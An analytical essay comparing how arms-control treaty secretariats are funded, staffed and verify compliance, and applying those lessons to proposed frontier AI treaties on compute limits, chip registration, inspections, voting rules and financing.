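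Late contributions brought the total to CHF 651,473 from 26 of the treaty's roughly 160 parties, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Eleventh Annual Pledging Conference* (2026). The unit spent about CHF 726,000 and covered most of the gap with money left over from 2024. Its staff gave up a planned pay rise for 2026. Two of the donors, Estonia and Finland, have since left the treaty.

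The unit never drew on its reserve of CHF 758,665, about a year's spending, even when it was in serious trouble. This caution was understandable, because the reserve could be spent only once and the unit had no assurance that donations would recover.

The Cluster Munitions unit has a mixed funding system, which worked better in 2025. The unit invoiced 110 parties, of which 69 paid and 41 paid nothing. The payments totaled CHF 517,743, slightly more than the approved budget, and included CHF 193,242 in extra voluntary contributions from nine states. The unit reported that parties still interpret their financial obligations differently.

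Mine Ban parties pay for their meetings separately, through assessed contributions to the UN, as the Convention's parties do, and they have had the same troubles. From 2016 to 2018 they shortened each annual meeting and had documents translated into fewer languages. By September 2019 they had paid 86.8 per cent of that year's bill, the lowest rate among the Geneva disarmament treaties, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Financial predictability and sustainability of UN assessed contributions* (2019).

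That paper also describes an incentive to pay late. The UN billed states in advance using cost estimates that were usually too high. A state that had not paid by the end of the year received a new invoice based on actual costs. If a meeting came in 20 per cent under its estimate, a state billed US$10,000 would have to pay in full and wait for a US$2,000 credit if it paid on time, but would owe only US$8,000 if it paid late. The Mine Ban president proposed fixing arrears at the original amount, the same rule that the Convention's parties adopted that November.

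The Arms Trade Treaty shows that writing a secretariat into a treaty does not prevent funding problems. Its article on the secretariat gives the office a firmer legal basis than any of the support units have, but the parties warned in the final report of their August 2026 conference that unpaid contributions put future meetings at risk. The conference still ran for the full five days, with 91 of the 118 parties taking part.

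### What the larger budgets buy

Some tasks appear only at the bottom of the table: routine inspections, permanent monitoring equipment, laboratory analysis and technical findings that do not depend on a government's own account. They are expensive mostly because they are continuous.

IAEA safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A state declares how much nuclear material each plant holds, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements:

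material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they must work out whether ordinary measurement error explains the gap. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras cover the months between visits, and inspectors can detect undeclared work from dust wiped off surfaces.

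The CTBTO monitors the whole planet rather than individual plants. Its treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories that record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. The organisation processes the data and sends them to the member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty was not in force.

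OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes, until it ended in 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical factories, where a pesticide production line might be adapted to make nerve agents. Before the pandemic they made about 240 such visits a year.

Even a well-funded inspectorate can miss a weapons programme if its mandate is too narrow. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a weapons programme elsewhere, including in buildings next door. The inspectors' mandate covered declared material, and they had little right to look further. States responded in 1997 with a model agreement that allows wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

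### Treaties that managed without much

The Convention's parties adopted all of its binding texts before the support unit existed, and they have adopted none since. This suggests that institutions with few staff and no power to check compliance or make decisions are not bound to fail.

The lack of new agreements came from disputes among states, which the unit's two officials could hardly have caused. In 2011 the parties considered a protocol on cluster munitions, but it failed because about fifty states thought it would undercut the full ban that others had already signed. In 2026 the obstacle was opposition to any negotiation on autonomous weapons. Still, having an office did not bring agreement in either case.

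The Antarctic Treaty operated for much longer without a secretariat. Twelve states signed it in 1959, it took effect in 1961, and its secretariat opened in Buenos Aires in 2004. In the meantime, the parties took turns hosting meetings, and in 1991 they agreed on an environmental protocol that bans mining. Under the treaty, states with decision-making rights can verify compliance by sending observers to any station on the continent at any time.

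Antarctica was an easy place to run such a system because there were few decision-makers, nearly all of them had scientists there, and a military base on the ice would have been hard to hide. Even so, by the early 1990s the decision-makers had come to agree broadly that they needed a secretariat. They then took about a decade to settle where to put it, chiefly because the United Kingdom objected to Argentina as the host.

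The US-Soviet arms treaties are the most impressive counterexamples. Under the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, each side watched the other with its own satellites and radars and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met privately in Geneva to discuss suspected violations. It had no inspectors and could not rule on a dispute. In a 1987 treaty, the two governments went further and agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under that treaty.

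The joint commission's weakness mattered when the two sides disagreed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989, under a different leader.

These treaties also cost far more than the size of the commission suggests. Each side paid for satellites, analysts and later its own inspection agency, on a scale no treaty secretariat has approached. The commission was small because two rich governments had the means to verify compliance themselves, which most of the Convention's 128 parties lack.

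The parties to the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying all their declared stocks in December 2024, with a support unit of two or three people and no inspectorate. Most of these governments had joined because they were ready to give up the weapons. Previously undeclared stocks turned up the following year, though the government concerned reported them itself.

Biological weapons are the most disputed case. CBW Events, a project that reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, as many had feared they would. It says people often call the treaty weak because it lacks institutions and verification.

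The treaty probably strengthened the taboo. But after joining, the Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. The treaty let a party that suspected a violation complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The absence of inspectors made little difference to states that meant to comply, but it allowed the Soviet Union to cheat for nearly two decades.

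### Lost days and missing reports

The best evidence for the opposite view is that small treaties lose meeting time. A week of the Convention's meetings was cancelled in 2017, and the Mine Ban Treaty's meetings were shortened, because neither treaty had cash reserves.

More recent losses have a different cause. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention planned three days for their annual meeting in December 2025 but closed it on the first day. They adopted an agenda but not a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). A break planned for 20 minutes lasted 90, after which the chair announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, CBW Events reported.

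Five officials and an intern from its support unit attended the biological weapons meeting. A month earlier, the Convention, with a support unit of two, had lost two days of its own annual meeting. Having more than twice the staff evidently made no difference to this type of dispute.

A different voting rule might have kept a single state from blocking decisions under the CCW. Like the CCW, the OPCW tries for consensus, but when that fails its members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights. Russia opposed both decisions and can obstruct the OPCW in other ways, but it cannot prevent a vote.

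Weak reporting is the other common charge. Fewer than half of the Convention's parties file the yearly compliance report, and other treaties do somewhat better:

- The Convention's compliance reports: 58 parties in 2022, or about 46 per cent
- Amended Protocol II on mines: 68 of 107 parties in 2025, or 64 per cent
- Biological Weapons Convention: a record 113 of 189 parties, or 60 per cent
- Convention on Cluster Munitions: 61 of 103 expected reports for 2023, or 59 per cent

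The first two figures come from the same support unit, but Amended Protocol II obliges its members to report, while the compliance reports rest on a political decision. The legal duty may therefore matter more than the number of staff. States that join a demanding protocol are also probably more diligent to begin with. Some members of the cluster munitions treaty still fail to report, even though it has a legal duty to report and a unit that sends reminders.

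Staff may still have helped increase reporting. In 2009, the year the parties created the support unit, about a quarter of them had filed compliance reports. By 2017 the rate had nearly doubled. Some of that growth would have happened without the unit, because the reporting scheme was only a few years old in 2009, and the rate has hardly changed since 2017.

Missing reports are poor evidence of bad faith. The United Nations listed Russia, China, the United States and Ukraine among the countries that had reported in 2017. Ireland and the Netherlands were not on the list, although they spoke in that meeting's discussion of finances and are dependable supporters of the treaty. The most likely explanation for their missing reports is an overworked official. The more serious weakness is that nobody checks the reports that do arrive, and more reminders would not fix that.

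### Large bodies also wait for their money

Late payment affects large treaty bodies as well as small ones. The United States is the largest contributor to the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, and since the 1980s its budget process has usually led it to pay international organisations late in the calendar year. These bodies therefore operate for most of each year without a large part of their income.

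Large secretariats have surprisingly small reserves. The IAEA's working capital fund holds about €15 million, enough to cover the whole agency's regular budget of more than €400 million a year for about two weeks. The Convention's equivalent fund could pay its staff for nearly eight months.

Size protects large secretariats from funding shortfalls better than savings do. If the OPCW is 10 per cent short, it can leave fifty posts empty, postpone buying equipment and carry on inspecting. The Convention's unit has only two officials, so leaving even one post empty would halve its staff. Large bodies can also ask interested governments for extra money for a particular laboratory or mission, which is easier than finding a donor for a conference secretary's salary.

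They also penalize members that don't pay. A member of the IAEA or the OPCW normally loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions, and the CTBTO's preparatory commission withdraws the vote after a year. Foreign ministries can cite these penalties when they ask their finance ministries for the money.

Treaties run by consensus need a substitute, and the biological weapons talks show how hard it is to find one. In August 2025 delegates discussed whether states in arrears should lose access to a proposed programme of technical help. According to CBW Events, they reached no conclusion, and opponents saw the idea as another barrier to taking part. Such a penalty would also fall mainly on poor countries, since rich countries in arrears don't need the help.

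### When delegation pays

In their influential paper *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that states hand work to an organisation, rather than dealing with one another directly, because it offers centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that a stable body with its own staff does the shared work in one place. Independence means that the body can act with some autonomy, within limits that its members set.

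A secretariat can be centralised without being independent. The Convention's support unit centralises paperwork but has almost no independence. OPCW inspectors have a good deal of both, because governments that distrust one another may still accept a laboratory result from someone who works for neither. Abbott and Snidal stressed this neutrality. An accusation from Washington or Moscow is easier to dismiss as political than the same finding from an international inspectorate, though governments do dismiss inspectorate findings too.

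Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Snidal developed the argument in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They expected states to centralise more when there are many of them, when they cannot easily see what the others are doing, and when the temptation to cheat is strong.

If every party had to inspect every other, *n* parties would need *n* × (*n* − 1) separate arrangements. That would be two for two states, 16,256 for the Convention's 128 parties, and 37,056 for the OPCW's 193 members. A joint inspectorate needs only one arrangement with each member.

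The cases fit this reasoning fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to cheat, but there were only two of them and they could see a great deal from space. The Antarctic states were few, and their stations were open to visitors. Chemical and nuclear plants are numerous, spread over many countries and hard to judge from outside, and the treaties that cover them have large inspectorates. The biological weapons treaty is the exception because it has no inspectors, despite having many parties and hidden laboratories. Its parties spent years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss violators while exposing its biodefence work and commercial secrets.

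The Convention has many parties, but its rules mostly concern conduct in battle, which a peacetime inspector could not observe. Its parties therefore gave up little by not delegating verification. They probably lost more by keeping the support work so weak, as the late search for a chair in 2025 suggests.

Delegation also carries a risk for states, because an independent body may act against their wishes. Members can respond by removing its head, as they did with the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have meant inspections there while Washington was preparing for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal found the dismissal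 unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

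## What a frontier AI treaty would ask of its institutions

Governments negotiating a frontier AI treaty would also have to decide how much independence to give the treaty's staff. The treaty would regulate a technology that private companies build partly in secret and that changes within months.

No existing treaty body does this work. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on the subject, and it creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The OPCW has studied how AI could help people design chemical weapons, but Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes that the organization cannot compel a company to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

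The institutions therefore exist only in proposals, and some analysts oppose AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. That incentive to get ahead is also why supporters of a treaty emphasize verification so strongly.

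### The tasks in the draft treaties

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

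Their limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform when they train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when they wrote, took about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same thresholds. The treaty's institutions would have five main tasks:

- **Registration.** Within 120 days, each party lists every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about US$500,000 in 2025. It updates the list at least every 90 days. It also reports each training run above 10²² FLOP before the run starts, with the code and data.
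- **Inspection.** Declared data centres accept continuous checks on site. If the treaty's council orders a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the host government must give access within 24 hours. Each party may face up to 20 of these a year.
- **Testing.** Technical staff evaluate models trained within the limits, and can pause a training run that produces worrying abilities.
- **Revising thresholds.** The head of the technical staff can change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
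- **Responding to violations.** An accused party acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The council can then demand extra monitoring, make the party give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits other parties to sabotage or bomb the data centre.

Most other detailed proposals share these ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of them led by Aaron Scher. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six provide for challenge inspections, and four require an authority to approve training runs in advance.

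An inspector walking through a data centre cannot see what the chips are calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

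Suppose a company declares that its data centre spent March running an existing chatbot. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a separate cluster that both governments trust, and compare the results. They could also use the power records to estimate the site's total computing. If the sample matches and the declared work accounts for the total, the company would have difficulty hiding a training run.

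Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that the leading international proposals all depend on mechanisms that do not yet work well enough for governments to rely on. A treaty body would therefore need engineers to develop its tools as well as inspectors to use them.

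Research is harder to monitor than chips, because a better training method can begin as an idea in one person's head. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), it might help that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. If AI systems take over more of the research, governments will learn less from interviews.

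### Who would decide, and who would pay

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlines four models: an expert commission, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a body that widens access to AI, and a joint safety laboratory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) goes further, with a draft moratorium on large training runs. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI organisation, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

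*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes that states agree on a general framework and add protocols to it. The proposal resembles the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons only in this legal structure, because one of the protocols could create a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes.

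The two drafts with the clearest rules come from closely connected researchers but differ sharply on voting. Scher and colleagues give control to an Executive Council, which oversees a Coalition Technical Body. *Article III*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, would create an International Superintelligence Agency controlled by a wider membership.

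| | US-China coalition | International Superintelligence Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China, with room for others | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
| Meetings of all parties | A review conference every three years | A conference at least once a year, with one vote each |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council |
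| Appointing the head of staff | Every council member must agree | Two-thirds of the council |
| Keeping an emergency threshold beyond 30 days | Every council member must agree | A majority, after 24 hours of seeking consensus |
| Regular budget | Assessed contributions from council members | Assessed contributions from all parties, on a scale derived from the UN's |

Neither draft's article on institutions sets a staff size or budget, but the number of inspectors can be roughly estimated. A week has 168 hours, and one inspector can cover about 35 of them after leave and training, so keeping one on site around the clock takes about five people. If governments gathered the world's large clusters into 100 data centres and kept one American and one Chinese inspector at each at all times, they would need about 1,000 inspectors. With cameras covering nights and weekends, 200 might be enough.

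The IAEA's safeguards department has 800 to 900 staff, which falls within that range. An AI body would also need people to test models, trace chips and improve the monitoring equipment, so its staff could easily be larger. It would spend much more on salaries than on meetings.

### Two officials and a 90-day wait

A unit of two officials, like the Convention's, could do some of the registration. If 128 parties each submitted a register every 90 days, about 512 would arrive each year, or two per working day. Two people could log them, circulate them and request any that were missing, much as the Convention's unit does with compliance reports.

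The treaty's institutions could not check who owns every frontier AI chip or where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Its survey of large sites located only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Finding them would take customs data, satellite images and intelligence reports, and satellites may miss any site with fewer than about 10,000 H100s.

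Two officials could also forward a complaint from one party to another, but they could not inspect data centres, test models or work out new thresholds. Even keeping the registers would be risky, because a list of every large cluster's location and equipment would attract spies, and a small office inside the UN would struggle to protect it.

The Convention's 90-day cash rule would cause a different problem. The rule suits a conference with a date and an agreed budget, so an AI treaty could hold its review conferences under it. The treaty could also collect registers and receive complaints, since neither requires a meeting.

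A similar rule for inspections would make the 24-hour deadline pointless. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If inspectors had to wait 90 days for funding, a state that had just started building could have a data centre three-quarters finished before they arrived. The rule would also delay emergency council sessions, since they can't be budgeted for three months ahead.

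The rule does not cover salaries, so inspectors already living near a data centre could keep working. But the Convention's staff stopped work in 2018 when the money for their salaries ran out. If resident inspectors did the same, a government could escape monitoring for a time by paying late. An AI body would therefore need enough cash to cover its inspectors' salaries for many months, and a separate sum for emergencies.

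### A missing chair and a blocked agenda

The Convention depends on diplomats who volunteer to chair its meetings, and the 2026 review conference had no president-designate for seven months. An AI treaty could probably still function with a similar vacancy at its large conferences, because parties would still submit registers and inspectors would keep working.

Some powers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are too urgent to depend on a volunteer. Only the director-general can tighten a threshold without waiting for the council, and someone with authority must be available to pause a dangerous training run. The draft therefore makes the director-general a paid official with a four-year term, renewable once. A rotating chair who serves for a year and works for a home government would lack the time and independence to exercise these powers.

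A paid post can also fall vacant. The United States and China would both have to agree on the director-general, and the draft has no rule for who takes over if they can't. A clause that keeps the previous director-general in office, or automatically promotes a deputy, would be a simple fix.

Consensus is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Under the Convention, nothing new happens when they disagree. In November 2026, one state's objection left the review conference without an agenda.

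In the Scher draft, disagreement between the United States and China sometimes favours caution and sometimes favours the state under suspicion. A training run above 10²² FLOP cannot start unless both American and Chinese inspectors approve it. But an emergency threshold lapses after 30 days if either country objects, and either can veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Each government would have access to the other's declared sites and could use its own intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones, though it could not insist on entering them.

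If an AI treaty required all its parties to agree on an agenda, a single objection could block revisions of thresholds and any collective response to a violation. The standing duties of registration, resident inspection and routine testing would continue, because they need no new decision each year. Negotiators who could not avoid a consensus rule should therefore write the urgent powers into the treaty itself and make the cautious outcome the default. For example, an emergency limit could stay in force until the council agreed to lift it.

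The rival draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would give the permanent members of the Security Council seats on its 15-member council but no veto over inspections. Eight votes would be enough if all members took part. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept this for their most valuable data centres. Scher and colleagues also argue that a small council could change the rules faster.

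Even a treaty body with only two members can fail. New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, had a commission that decided by consensus, and Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, as Akash Wasil and colleagues describe in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

### Five years between reviews

The Convention's last two review conferences were five years apart, and ChatGPT appeared between them. If a frontier AI treaty could revise its technical limits only at such conferences, those limits would soon be out of date.

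Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, as researchers find better methods. If the trend continued, the amount needed after *n* years to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would be:

computing needed = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

After three years, the interval in the draft, the training run would need about 3.7 × 10²² operations, and inspectors would still have to approve it. After five years it would need about 4.1 × 10²¹, which is below the reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unregistered, could complete it in about three days. The draft restricts research partly to slow this trend, so the calculation applies to a treaty without such restrictions, or one whose restrictions fail.

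Progress can also be much faster than the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of progress at the usual rate.

Another such invention could arrive with little warning. If it came soon after a review conference, the limits would immediately be about two years out of date and would stay in force for nearly five more years. The technical staff would therefore need the power to change tests and thresholds between conferences, subject to a later veto.

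An infrequent conference would still suit less urgent questions, such as the treaty's purpose, its membership and the conditions for ending it. Finke recommends that governments limit AI for a fixed period and, at the start of that period, create a new organisation to work out when they can safely relax the limits. A conference held every five years could receive the organisation's conclusions.

The parties would have to deal with a withdrawal between reviews, because waiting for the next one would take too long. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that the remaining parties can respond if a state outside the treaty starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues prefer 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

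### The case for a light treaty

Governments could do much of the checking that this section has so far assigned to the treaty's own staff. Even the Scher draft gives its technical body "only those few functions which must be centralized" and has the United States and China run their own verification programmes in parallel. Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with power to pause development. A small office could then call the meetings and circulate the results.

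The UK AI Security Institute is an example of what a national body can contribute to a frontier AI treaty. The British government set it up in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. By the mid-2020s it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before companies release them.

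That is roughly sixty times the Convention's annual cost, and not far below the budget of the OPCW. A light treaty would therefore have a small central budget, but its members would still pay for the expertise through their national budgets. One country's late payment would then not stop another's tests. Members could also start with people and equipment they already have, while a new international body might spend years hiring. Companies may be more willing to show unreleased models to their own government than to an office with staff from rival states.

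The UN already has bodies that could do some of the convening. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a resolution of 26 August 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The panel's 40 experts assess evidence about AI, and the dialogue brings governments together to discuss it, but neither body can inspect a data centre or order a test. The panel is close to the expert commission that Ho and colleagues described in 2023.

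An AI treaty that borrowed its staff from the UN, as the Convention did until 2009, would be exposed to changes in the UN leadership's priorities. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of the next Secretary-General critical because António Guterres, who made AI a priority, is stepping down.

The main weakness of a light treaty is that it relies on governments trusting each other's tests. When a government's own institute clears the country's companies, the result is about as independent as a compliance report the government writes itself. Rivals would want to see the evidence, which includes trade secrets and possibly military secrets. Few countries have an institute that could test a frontier model. An institute also answers to ministers, who can change its priorities or cut its budget without consulting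 the treaty's other parties.

Joint testing could help. Two institutes could run an agreed set of tests on the same model and publish any disagreement. But if ten institutes each checked all the others, they would need 90 separate arrangements, and at around that number a shared inspectorate starts to look simpler.

A light treaty is therefore a sensible way to share test results, agree on methods and warn others about dangerous models, especially among friendly states. Two or three officials could support that work, and the Convention's experience suggests they could keep it going for years. A light treaty would be a poor way for the United States and China to enforce a ban on large training runs, because each would suspect the other of hiding them. They would need access to each other's data centres, whether the inspectors worked for an international body or for the two governments.

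### Making sure the money arrives

The Scher draft relies on very few payers. If the United States and China shared the cost equally, a late payment by either would hold up half the budget. Brazil's share of the Convention's bill was about 4 per cent, and its unpaid contributions still did real damage. The International Superintelligence Agency would spread the cost among all its parties, with a minimum and a maximum contribution, but it would also depend on governments paying on time.

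Fees on the industry could reduce that dependence. A charge of US$5 a year on each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would raise about US$101 million, more than the UK institute's budget. This would add little to owners' costs, since an H100 cost about US$31,000 in 2025. A one-off charge at the factory would be easiest to collect, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips.

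The drawback of a yearly charge on registered chips is that the inspectors' income would grow with the industry they were supposed to restrain. If the treaty body limited chip production or ordered chips destroyed, it would cut its own budget. The charge would also give owners another reason not to register their chips, though a ban would give them a much stronger one. Governments would still have to make companies pay, and some legislatures would object to an international tax.

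Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases its plan for a joint project to build human-level AI on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964. Intelsat charged for the use of its satellites, and an AI project could presumably fund itself by selling access to its models. It would then have a commercial interest in building them quickly, so it should not also employ the treaty's inspectors.

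An endowment would better protect the staff from political pressure. If the body spent 3 per cent of its capital each year, an annual budget of US$100 million would require an initial endowment of about US$3.3 billion. On the same basis, the Convention's US$1.4 million a year would need about US$47 million. Governments that have trouble paying yearly contributions may be unable to provide billions in advance, and any that did would lose some control over the body.

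A fixed endowment would also be poorly suited to rising costs. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, more actors can break the rules, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive. A smaller endowment that covered a year or two of inspectors' salaries would be more realistic, with contributions or fees paying for the rest.

Taking away a state's vote works reasonably well as a penalty in large organisations, but it does not suit a council of two. If the United States fell behind on its payments and lost its vote, China would govern the treaty alone, and the United States would probably leave. The penalty is more practical in a council of 15, though it would bother a large state that can get its way by other means less than a small state that values its seat.

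Access to chips might be a stronger incentive. The Scher draft already requires the technical body to approve every transfer of AI chips, so that body could withhold approval from a party that owed two years' contributions. This would affect the United States, where companies design most of these chips, less than countries that import them. The body should never suspend inspections as a penalty, because a government could then escape monitoring by refusing to pay for it.
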